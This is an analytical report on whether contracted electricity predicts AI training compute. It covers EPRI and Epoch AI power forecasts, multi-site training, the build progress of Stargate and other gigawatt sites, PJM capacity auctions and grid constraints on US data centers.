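Over a decade, training compute grows much more than the power used for it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes the difference to a 12-fold improvement in hardware efficiency, an 8-fold gain from less precise numbers and a 4-fold increase in training time. Together, these cut the power needed for a given amount of training by a factor of almost 400.

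Power could become a better guide to growth in training compute in the next few years. Developers have already moved to 8-bit numbers. On current trends, training runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027, though Epoch AI's 90% range is 2025 to 2029. To keep increasing compute at the same rate after that, developers would have to add chips faster, and most of those chips would need new power.

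### The EPRI and Epoch AI forecast

The August 2025 forecast for EPRI runs this conversion in the other direction. It starts with the growth of training compute and works out how much power the largest single run will need:

**Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)**

For example, if each year compute grows fourfold, efficiency improves by 40% and runs get 26% longer, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3. The actual trend since 2018 is 2.2 times a year.

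For the years to 2030, the forecasters changed two of the three inputs:

| Input | Past yearly growth | Forecast yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Energy efficiency | 26% to 40% | 33% to 52% |
| Training time | 26% to 50% | 10% to 20% |

The higher efficiency figure assumes that switching to 8-bit numbers doubles efficiency over five years, on top of better chips. The forecasters expected training time to grow more slowly because companies are under pressure to release new models quickly.

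In a simulation of many random combinations of the three growth rates, power grew by a median factor of 2.6 a year, and 80% of the results were between 2.2 and 2.9.

The forecast starts from a trend value of about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Three years of growth at those two rates gives 0.9 to 2 GW, which the forecast rounds to 1 to 2 GW for the largest run in 2028. Five years gives 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The 2030 range is wide because a modest difference in yearly growth compounds. These figures are for facility power, including cooling.

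Uncertainty about the growth of training compute contributes most to the range of power needed in 2030. If the other inputs stay fixed, growth of 4.9 times a year requires almost five times as much power in 2030 as growth of 3.6 times a year. The range for efficiency changes the power needed by a factor of two, and the range for training time changes it by a factor of about 1.5.

Slower growth in training time is still the main reason the forecast is higher than the past trend, but this assumption is debatable. When runs can no longer get much longer, developers might build bigger clusters to compensate, as the forecast assumes, or accept slower growth in compute. Better chips reduce power use in the formula, but they could increase it if developers used them to train larger models.

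In a dataset that EPRI cites as a cross-check, the power of leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of about 1.95 a year. At that rate, 80 MW would become about 2.3 GW by 2030, roughly half the bottom of the main range. The dataset includes some machines for scientific research, so it is a less direct measure of frontier training.

The forecasters did not model whether anyone could supply so much power, and they doubted that a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030, even across several sites. A run of 1 to 2 GW looks much easier to power, since Colossus 2 already had more than 1.2 GW of IT power in late 2026. Cost could be a bigger obstacle later. At $30 billion per gigawatt, 16 GW of data centers would cost about $480 billion.

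### Training across several sites

The conversion so far assumes each training run happens in one place. During training, chips work on different pieces of data or different parts of a model and regularly combine their results to update a shared set of weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior. If the chips are in different cities, they must exchange these results over long-distance fiber. The delays can leave chips idle, which lowers utilization, and the extra fiber costs money.

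Developers have already trained models across multiple data centers. Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area and has reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart, according to EPRI. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* says OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were also trained on multiple clusters, though separate clusters can be close together. In its June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI still described training across several campuses as uncommon and said developers had demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

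Much longer distances seem possible. In an October 2025 report, Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW training run across about a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, though it thought developers would probably build single sites of several gigawatts first. In early 2025, Anthropic predicted that frontier runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027, at least two and a half times the top of the forecast range for early 2028.

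Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. EPRI notes that training them this way may use different infrastructure from earlier stages, which could help developers distribute training.

When a company can train one model across several sites, its largest site no longer limits its largest run. Suppose a company trains a model on five 600 MW campuses in five states. Each utility would see a fairly ordinary request for a large data center, and none of the five records would show that the campuses were part of a 3 GW run. Looking only at the biggest campus would underestimate the run by 80%. Adding up all the company's sites would give an upper limit, but would also include sites that had no part in the training.

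A 3 GW campus might never host a 3 GW training run, because its owner could divide it among several models or customers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that a whole site does not necessarily serve a single run.

The size of the largest site depends partly on what counts as one site. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner, even if no network connects them. A utility might list the same buildings as several customers. High-capacity fiber between distant campuses would be a better clue that a company plans to train one model across them, but it does not appear in power contracts.

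## Does contracted power track planned training scale?

Outsiders can often find out how much power a developer planned for a site and can estimate how much computing equipment it eventually installed. They rarely learn which models a company trained there or how many chips it used for each. It is therefore much easier to test whether planned power leads to running data centers than whether it leads to larger training runs.

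### How Epoch AI estimates what was built

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment is a good clue to its size. Analysts at Epoch AI count the cooling units in satellite images, measure their fans and estimate the capacity of each unit with a statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products. The rest is arithmetic:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

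The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and used the model to estimate 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out to about 212 MW at the industry's standard conversion.

If a company discloses its chips, Epoch AI can estimate a site's power without using its cooling model. A SpaceX stock-market filing gave about 210 MW of server power for the first 110,000 chips at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site. *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI's dated timeline of the site, adds 14% for networking and other equipment, for a total of 239 MW of IT power.

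Analysts also compare power estimates from different sources. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

In principle, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, because operators can run the same equipment at different speeds. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model gave 77% to 118% of that figure. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts initially applied the cooling-tower model to a different type of cooler and got 1.5 GW for one building, which Epoch AI now puts at 369 MW of IT power. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, so the analysts rely on permits, generators and chip data instead.

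A data center's start date is harder to determine from overhead images than its size. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete. Companies also differ on whether "operational" means that the power is on or that the computers are on.

### Stargate: 9 GW planned, about 1.2 GW running

Stargate is a $500 billion program by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build data centers for OpenAI. In September 2025, OpenAI announced five new sites and 7 GW of planned capacity over three years, toward a 10 GW commitment, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project*.

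By April 2026, the program had seven US sites with more than 9 GW of planned facility power, but only about 0.3 GW was operating. Epoch AI first put operating power at 0.6 GW, then corrected the figure on April 23 after Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational in Abilene. Epoch AI interpreted the 200 MW as IT power, which corresponds to about 0.3 GW of facility power.

The mistake came from two buildings that looked complete in satellite images but were not yet running. Building permits had given March 2026 as their completion date, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that they started running in late May, but Cleanview, citing the developer Crusoe, says they were still offline in June.

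| Site | Planned facility power (GW) | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | All eight buildings running in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | First building August 2027, all ten November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Complete in 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Complete in late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Complete in late 2028 |
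| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Complete in late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | No date |

Abilene alone brings Stargate's running capacity to about 1.2 GW, an eighth of the plan, though part of that figure is still an estimate. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated a November date for those two by comparing their progress with that of earlier buildings.

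The other sites are much further behind. Vantage, the Shackelford County developer, had promised to hand over its first building in late 2026. State filings now list February 2027 as the end of construction, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installation and testing. According to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers*, the partners planned in September 2025 to develop Milam County and Lordstown over the next 18 months, and said the two sites could scale to 1.5 GW. Seven months later, Epoch AI did not expect Milam County to be complete until late 2028 and had no completion date for Lordstown.

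All seven sites showed some activity by April, unlike most projects in the Texas queue, so the 9 GW was not fictitious. But in the program's second year, planned capacity overstated current computing about thirtyfold in April and eightfold in November.

### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five US sites would each pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Its later figures are for IT power. At its default ratios, 1 GW of facility power corresponds to about 830 MW of IT power at a hyperscaler's site and about 710 MW at other sites.

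| Site | Forecast to pass 1 GW | IT power, early November 2026 (MW) | Approximate facility power (MW) | Estimated to have passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1,037 | 1,240 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 | 1,320 | June 2026 |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 636 | 760 | Not yet |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 | 810 | Not yet |
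| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 | 1,180 | November 2026 |

Three sites had probably reached 1 GW, although comparing the IT figures directly with the forecast would suggest that only New Carlisle had. By the end of November, Epoch AI had also raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW of IT power, or roughly 1.7 GW of facility power.

New Carlisle was about two months late, while Colossus 2 and Abilene were about four months late. These are sizable errors for forecasts made only two to eight months ahead for buildings already under construction. xAI itself had projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW 12 months after construction began, but it took more than 15.

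Epoch AI's later estimates are not an independent test of its forecasts, but other evidence supports them. Cleanview did a separate satellite analysis and also found that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March. Oracle's September statement confirms that Abilene did not reach 1 GW by July, since six buildings would draw only about 880 MW. Forecasters had disagreed about which site would reach 1 GW first. SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

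The two sites still below 1 GW may not be late in the same sense. Epoch AI called Fayetteville, which it now lists as Fairwater Atlanta, a borderline case from the start. It cut Prometheus's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after removing buildings that turned out not to hold the AI chips it had assumed, according to its *Changelog*. If Prometheus's IT power is 1.4 times the estimate, which is within the margin of error, the site has already passed 1 GW.

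The forecasts were more accurate for size than for timing. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and it reached 1.48 million. The five sites' combined power was also fairly close to the forecast. At the end of July, they had about 4.6 GW of facility power on the same conversions, compared with the 5 GW or more that the forecast implied. Colossus 2 was well above 1 GW, which offset much of the shortfall at the other sites.

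### When the power arrives before the computers

Those forecasts came mainly from construction evidence. A more direct test of power records is to compare the load that grid companies prepared for with what the site runs.

| Site | Power record | Running in late 2026 (GW) | Planned (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Substations for 1.2 GW | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 1.48 GW of load planned for 2026 | 0.4 | 2.7 by 2028 |
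| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 1.8 GW of load requested | 0 | 2.0 by 2028 |

The last two columns show facility power, converted from Epoch AI's IT figures.

At Abilene, substation capacity almost exactly matched the finished site's power demand. The comparison is partly circular because Epoch AI used the substations as one source for its estimate of that demand, but Crusoe's and Oracle's figures of 103 MW of IT power per building support the match.

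At Fairwater, the grid plan was too high for 2026 and too low for the finished campus. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in the area in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists one operating building, which started in April. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be running by September 2027. Microsoft has since replaced part of the original layout with nine new buildings, and Epoch AI now expects the full 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028.

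Company announcements can also make it harder to tell how much of a campus is running. In June 2026, Microsoft said Fairwater was "fully operational" ahead of schedule, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). That was presumably true of the part Microsoft meant, but the operating building accounts for only 16% of the IT power Epoch AI expects on the campus.

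Hyperion has the longest gap between power becoming available and computing starting. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that power stations for a 1.8 GW load will be in service by December 1, 2026, and that the first computers will start 13 months later, in January 2028. The projected start has not changed since November 2025. Meta says Hyperion will eventually have more than 5 GW and raised its planned investment to over $50 billion in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (2026). Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will reach 5 GW. For Hyperion, the grid request is a much better guide than the announcement to what Meta is building now.

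### A site can change users

A site's power capacity doesn't reliably show which company will use it. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but it dropped the expansion in March 2026, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. The same developer is still building there, so a local power record could look the same before and after the change. An estimate of OpenAI's planned capacity would need to drop by 900 MW, but an industry-wide total would stay the same.

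xAI built Colossus 1, which has about 340 MW of IT power, for its own models. In May 2026, Anthropic, a direct competitor, agreed to use all of it, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

SpaceX, which owns both sites, also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month. In mid-2026 the two sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 left SpaceX's AI lab with about 1.1 million, and the Google deal would have reduced that to around 800,000 if SpaceX had added no more chips. An estimate of the lab's computing capacity based on the power at the two sites would therefore have been too high.

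At other sites, outsiders have to guess who the user is. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* named Meta as the "speculative" user of a large campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and cut the campus's projected computing capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A week later, Epoch AI revised its list of chips at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, and its estimate of the site's computing capacity fell by 45%, while its estimate of the site's power fell by only 1%.

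### How much of a company's capacity goes to training

Even a perfect list of an AI company's data centers would not reveal the size of its training runs, because the company also uses its chips to serve customers, test ideas on smaller models and generate training data. The final run, which produces the released model, uses a small part of the company's total compute.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. Serving users cost about $2 billion more, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's analysis.

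| Use of OpenAI's computing, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data and other research | $4.5 billion | 64% |
| Serving users | $2 billion | 29% |

Epoch AI explains that the training figure covers all models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025, so it does not match the calendar year exactly. Any single run cost less than the total.

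OpenAI's computing bill rose to $16.3 billion in 2025, with about half going to research and development, according to Epoch AI. At Anthropic, research and training took most of the computing budget. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will devote 35% of its computing to experiments, 20% to generating training data, and about 20% each to training runs and outside customers. That share for training runs is much higher than OpenAI's 7%, though the two figures may cover different activities.

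A training run that uses a small share of a company's annual computing can use a much larger share of its power during the run, because the run does not last all year. Suppose a company has 2,000 MW of IT power, uses half of its computing for research and development, and spends a tenth of that half on final training runs. Final runs then take 5% of the year's computing, equivalent to 100 MW running nonstop. If one 100-day run used all of that computing, it would draw about 365 MW, or 18% of the company's capacity. An outsider who assumed that the run used all 2,000 MW would overestimate its power use more than fivefold.

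At the end of 2024, Meta owned chips equivalent to more than 700,000 H100s and had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. Its largest disclosed training run in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 chips. That was about a third of the cluster and less than 5% of the company's total. Meta used much of the rest to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users.

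Training compute can also fall while power capacity grows. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI called this an exception to OpenAI's usual pattern of increasing training compute about 100-fold with each full generation. It thought rapid growth could return as more computing became available.

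### What AI insiders predicted

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the boldest power forecasts, predicting that the largest training clusters would grow about tenfold every two years. The table compares his round numbers with the largest sites that Epoch AI tracks.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Largest site by power |
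|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 MW, 100,000 H100-equivalents | Colossus 1: 139 MW of IT power, 100,000 |
| 2026 | 1 GW, 1 million | Colossus 2: 1,246 MW of IT power, 1.48 million |
| 2028 | 10 GW, 10 million | Fairwater Wisconsin (planned): 2,263 MW of IT power, 4.5 million |
| 2030 | 100 GW, 100 million | – |

The 2026 forecast has held up very well, at least for the size of the site, but the 2028 forecast looks too high for a single location. Fairwater would have about 2.7 GW of facility power, just over a quarter of the 10 GW forecast. It would still have almost half of the forecast computing capacity because chips have become more efficient. A company could still reach 10 GW by linking several sites.

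Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) predicts that the US AI industry will need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. It forecasts that a single training run will use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of companies competing, frontier training would take 20 to 25 GW of the total. Anthropic used these numbers to argue for faster permits and grid connections, so it had a reason to prefer high ones. It had also already postponed its forecast date for 5 GW runs by a year.

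A 2 GW site in 2027 is plausible. Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 in early 2027, or about 2.1 GW of facility power, though several companies share the site. Anthropic's largest known site is New Carlisle. In *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Epoch AI projects that the site will stay at 1,037 MW of IT power until March 2028 and then grow to 1,925 MW. Anthropic would probably have to combine sites to train a model with 2 GW in 2027.

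No site that Epoch AI expects to be complete by 2028 comes close to 5 GW. Epoch AI includes only projects under construction, so a larger one could still appear. But Anthropic itself estimated that a gigawatt-scale data center could take up to two years to build and that developers would need approvals by 2026 to open in 2028. A single 5 GW site for 2028 should therefore be visible by now. EPRI's forecast that the largest training run in 2028 will need 1 to 2 GW fits the sites under construction much better.

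The 50 GW forecast for the whole US industry looks more realistic. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026 had 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing, which suggests a worldwide total of about 44 GW if the other sites are similarly efficient. If half to three-quarters of that is in the United States, US capacity would have to grow by roughly 25% to 50% a year to reach 50 GW by the end of 2028. The worldwide total is very uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for its coverage is 30% to 79%, so the total could be between 26 and 68 GW.

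Forecasts have also been too low. Anthropic cites a 2023 report by the equipment maker Schneider Electric that predicted 14 to 19 GW of AI demand worldwide by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that capacity had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025.

### How strong is the relationship?

A site's power is closely related to its computing capacity once construction is well under way. Ranking the five largest operating sites by IT power gives the same order as ranking them by H100-equivalents, except that New Carlisle and Abilene change places. Some of this agreement is automatic, since Epoch AI often calculates computing capacity from power. Timing is much less predictable, with errors of two to four months at sites near completion and more than a year at Hyperion. For training, a site's power indicates little more than the upper limit on the size of a run it could host alone.

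One campus can be a very misleading guide to a company's total capacity. At the end of 2025, Abilene had 206 MW of IT power, about 11% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. New Carlisle had 626 MW, about 45% of Anthropic's capacity if Anthropic had the 1.4 GW that OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors. Anyone who looked at only these two flagship sites would have concluded that Anthropic had three times as much computing capacity as OpenAI, when it probably had less.

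Company totals are better, but they do not rank training runs reliably either. Epoch AI estimates that five developers had the following computing at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
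| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

SpaceXAI probably had the least computing power, yet its Grok 4 training run was the largest known to Epoch AI. The other companies disclose less about their models and may have done larger runs. Even so, a company with a third of OpenAI's computing power could evidently train a frontier model by using a larger share of its chips for one run.

Power and training compute have both grown quickly across the industry for years. Any two quantities that rise steadily will be highly correlated, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that one predicts the other. Stronger evidence would be training runs growing fastest in the years when companies added the most power. Too few recent runs have known sizes to check this, and OpenAI's experience in 2025 is evidence against it.

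The five developers in the table also had only about 6 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that the rest mostly served other uses, including cloud customers and recommendation systems. Industry-wide power is therefore reasonable evidence of the world's total AI compute over the next year or two, but the largest training run could grow much faster or slower than that total.

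## Why power commitments can change when AI demand does not

A company can sign for power only if a supplier can deliver it. Contracted power is therefore the smaller of two amounts: what buyers want and what suppliers can provide in time. Suppose AI companies want 10 GW in a region where utilities can deliver only 4 GW:

| Change | Wanted (GW) | Deliverable (GW) | Contracted (GW) | Likely effect on price |
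|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Demand grows | 15 | 4 | 4 | Rises |
| Supply grows | 10 | 6 | 6 | Falls |
| Both grow | 15 | 6 | 6 | Could go either way |
| Demand halves | 5 | 4 | 4 | Falls |

When AI companies want more power than utilities can deliver, supply limits how much they can contract. The contracted total can then grow by half when utilities finish new lines, even if AI companies want no more power than before. Demand can also halve without changing the total, as long as it still exceeds supply.

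Prices help distinguish weak demand from limited supply because buyers bid more when demand outruns supply. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) uses this reasoning to explain why US power supply has barely grown in four decades. If the country had been unable to build enough, electricity prices should have risen. After inflation, they have been roughly flat for 20 years, so weak demand is the more likely cause.

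### What PJM's capacity prices show

PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. It also pays some customers to promise to cut their use in emergencies. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results for delivery years that run from June to May:

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Simulated price without cap | Capacity bought (GW) |
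|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | 147.5 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | 135.7 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 134.2 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 134.5 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 138.3 |

The price PJM paid for capacity rose more than ninefold in one year, while the amount it bought fell by 8%. If only demand had grown, the amount should have risen, so supply must have tightened too, at least as PJM measures it. That year PJM began counting less of plants' capacity as dependable, which explains part of the drop in the amount bought.

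The last two auctions left PJM about 6.5 GW and 6.8 GW short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the earlier shortfall both to a surge in data center load and to global supply chain problems.

Since the 2026/27 auction, a price cap has hidden much of the signal. PJM agreed on the cap with FERC and the governors of its 13 states to protect customers, and the price has reached it in all three auctions since then. The latest price was 2.5% lower than the one before only because the cap fell. In PJM's simulation without a cap, the price rose by about 5%.

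The cap also keeps prices from showing where power is scarcest. Every area paid $325 in the latest auction, but the simulated price was $776.69 in the area served by ComEd, northern Illinois's utility. Even the simulated prices may be too low, because PJM's ordinary rules limit the region-wide price to about $550. The simulation also assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers without the cap.

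PJM decides how much capacity to buy by multiplying its forecast of peak demand by a factor that allows for reserves and plant failures. A duplicate request included in the forecast therefore raises the capacity price just as a real data center would, so analysts cannot use a high price to confirm that the forecast was right.

PJM's requirement rose by 3.6 GW between the last two auctions, but only about 1.3 GW of that came from higher forecast demand, mostly from large loads. The other 2.3 GW came from an increase in the factor. PJM bought 3.7 GW more than the year before, but new plants and uprates provided only 0.5 GW of that. Most of the increase came from crediting existing plants with more capacity and from plants that had stayed out of the previous auction.

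The market monitor attributes 38% of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, and 46% of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions, according to BTW Media. The monitor calls data-center growth the main reason for the high prices, Utility Dive reported.

High prices have brought little new supply so far. PJM held the latest auction only 23 months before the delivery year, too late to start building most large plants. PJM has also said that a price guaranteed for a single year cannot secure enough supply, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

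Data centers have little reason to cut back either. At $325 per megawatt-day, 1 GW of capacity costs about $119 million a year, up from $11 million at the 2024/25 price. The annual increase is less than half a percent of the $30 billion it typically costs to build a 1 GW AI data center. Capacity prices are therefore evidence that PJM is short of supply, but they are a poor measure of how much AI companies would pay for power.

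PJM is planning a special purchase of additional supply (PJM, 2026). If the purchase leads to new plants, data centers could sign more power contracts simply because more power is available.

### Does power limit AI?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), says some utilities have reported waits of 7 to 10 years for a grid connection. The study also cites a federal advisory council's finding that the wait for transformers had grown from less than a year in 2020 to between two and five years.

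Microsoft has disclosed $80 billion of orders for its Azure cloud service that it cannot fill because it lacks power, according to Stonepeak's *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America*. Stonepeak invests in infrastructure, so it gains if investors believe power is scarce. But if the figure is right, Microsoft's power contracts understate what its customers want.

Epoch AI doesn't think power will slow AI much. In a frontier data center, chips cost about ten times as much as power. If power prices tripled, the combined cost of chips and power would rise by only about 18%, so companies can afford faster options such as gas turbines and solar panels with batteries. Epoch AI expects power bottlenecks to add months to construction, not years. It uses 100 GW as an aggressive estimate of US AI power demand in 2030, and calculates that two turbine makers alone plan to produce more than 200 GW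 of turbines by then.

Those turbines are for customers worldwide, and many will not go to AI. One company can pay to move ahead in the line for equipment, but the whole industry can't unless factories expand or other buyers give up their places. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that several major manufacturers have sold three to four years of output of their main equipment. Expanding a factory can take two to three years.

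Well-funded projects can also be refused permission they need. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office refused to let the gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, one of the Stargate sites, cross state land.

Norris and colleagues studied the cheaper option of connecting data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is busiest. Utilities build for a few hours of extreme demand, but average demand on the grids in the study was only 53% of the peak. Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW and adds data centers that draw a constant 5 GW. The data centers can run at full power when other customers use 90 GW, but must cut 3 GW when other customers use 98 GW.

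The Duke team applied this calculation to nine years of hourly demand on 22 grids that cover 95% of the country's peak demand. The grids could take 76 GW of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity, or 126 GW if they gave up 1%. At 0.25%, customers would cut their use during about 85 hours a year, for an average of 1.7 hours at a time. In most of those hours they would keep at least half their power.

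The study leaves out transmission-line limits, so a data center could still overload its local grid. It also finds only 13 to 24 GW of room in PJM at these two rates, less than the 30 GW that PJM expects data centers to add to peak demand by 2030. Its lead author has since taken an energy policy job at Google, which would benefit from faster connections, according to Latitude Media's *The long-term grid impacts of data center flexibility*.

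Data centers may not keep their promises to cut power use. PJM can ask for cuts in an emergency but cannot enforce them at individual data centers, according to Latitude Media's *Is data center flexibility a regulatory fiction*. The article describes a hypothetical case from PJM's market monitor in which 20 GW of data centers join the grid. If they all agreed to cut their use when asked, existing customers would pay about $396 million more a year. If a tenth of the new load opted out, they would pay $5.48 billion more. PJM has since been developing rules to connect large loads sooner if they operate flexibly.

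The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Epoch AI for the largest projects. The three sites that passed 1 GW did so two to four months later than forecast. But these sites belong to companies that can pay for almost any workaround, and they were already under construction when Epoch AI made its forecasts. Smaller developers may wait much longer. PJM's two shortfalls also show that regional supply is not keeping up with demand.

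Chips seem to limit AI computing in China more than power does. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centers in 2025 and found that people treated energy for data centers as a "solved problem." Epoch AI argues that even with unlimited power, China would still be behind in computing because it has too few chips and they are less capable. A new power contract in China is therefore weak evidence of more AI computing.

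### Was half of 2026 capacity delayed or canceled?

In April 2026, The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*, citing Bloomberg, reported that nearly half of planned US data center projects "are being delayed or canceled." Semafor described the same Bloomberg story more cautiously, saying nearly half of the projects planned for the year were expected to be delayed or canceled.

The research firm Sightline Climate (2026) predicted that 30% to 50% of the data-center capacity planned worldwide for 2026 would not open by the end of the year. Of at least 16 GW planned, about 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced. The firm had counted just nine canceled projects, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*.

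Even this forecast implied growth. If 30% to 50% of the 16 GW were late, 8 to 11 GW would still open. Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

But Sightline's numbers are hard to reconcile. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so if only 5 GW was under construction early in the year, 8 GW could hardly open by December. Sightline may have missed a lot of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say satellite images showed more than 5 GW under construction at sites built by the two largest hyperscalers alone. The DNV forecast for Texas also put US growth at 13.1 GW in the year to July 2025. That is more than twice Sightline's worldwide figure for 2025, although Sightline tracks only large projects announced since 2024.

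Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis, where Knuhtsen and colleagues work, had changed its own forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for North American data centers that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for leased ones. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to investors, and a stable forecast can still be wrong. But the company had already left out most of the doubtful projects, so it had little reason to revise its forecast when they were delayed.

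The headline was therefore wrong. It turned a worldwide forecast, mostly about delays, into a claim about US projects that had already failed. But delays are common. Sightline found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late.

### Local opposition

Officials have paused data centers in northern Virginia as well as in Texas. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more than 250 of them (WTOP News, *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes*, 2026). On September 1, its supervisors postponed a vote on a proposal that would have stopped 23 projects (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*, 2026). In November, they approved a 12-month pause on new data centers and electrical substations (Cornfield, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, 2026).

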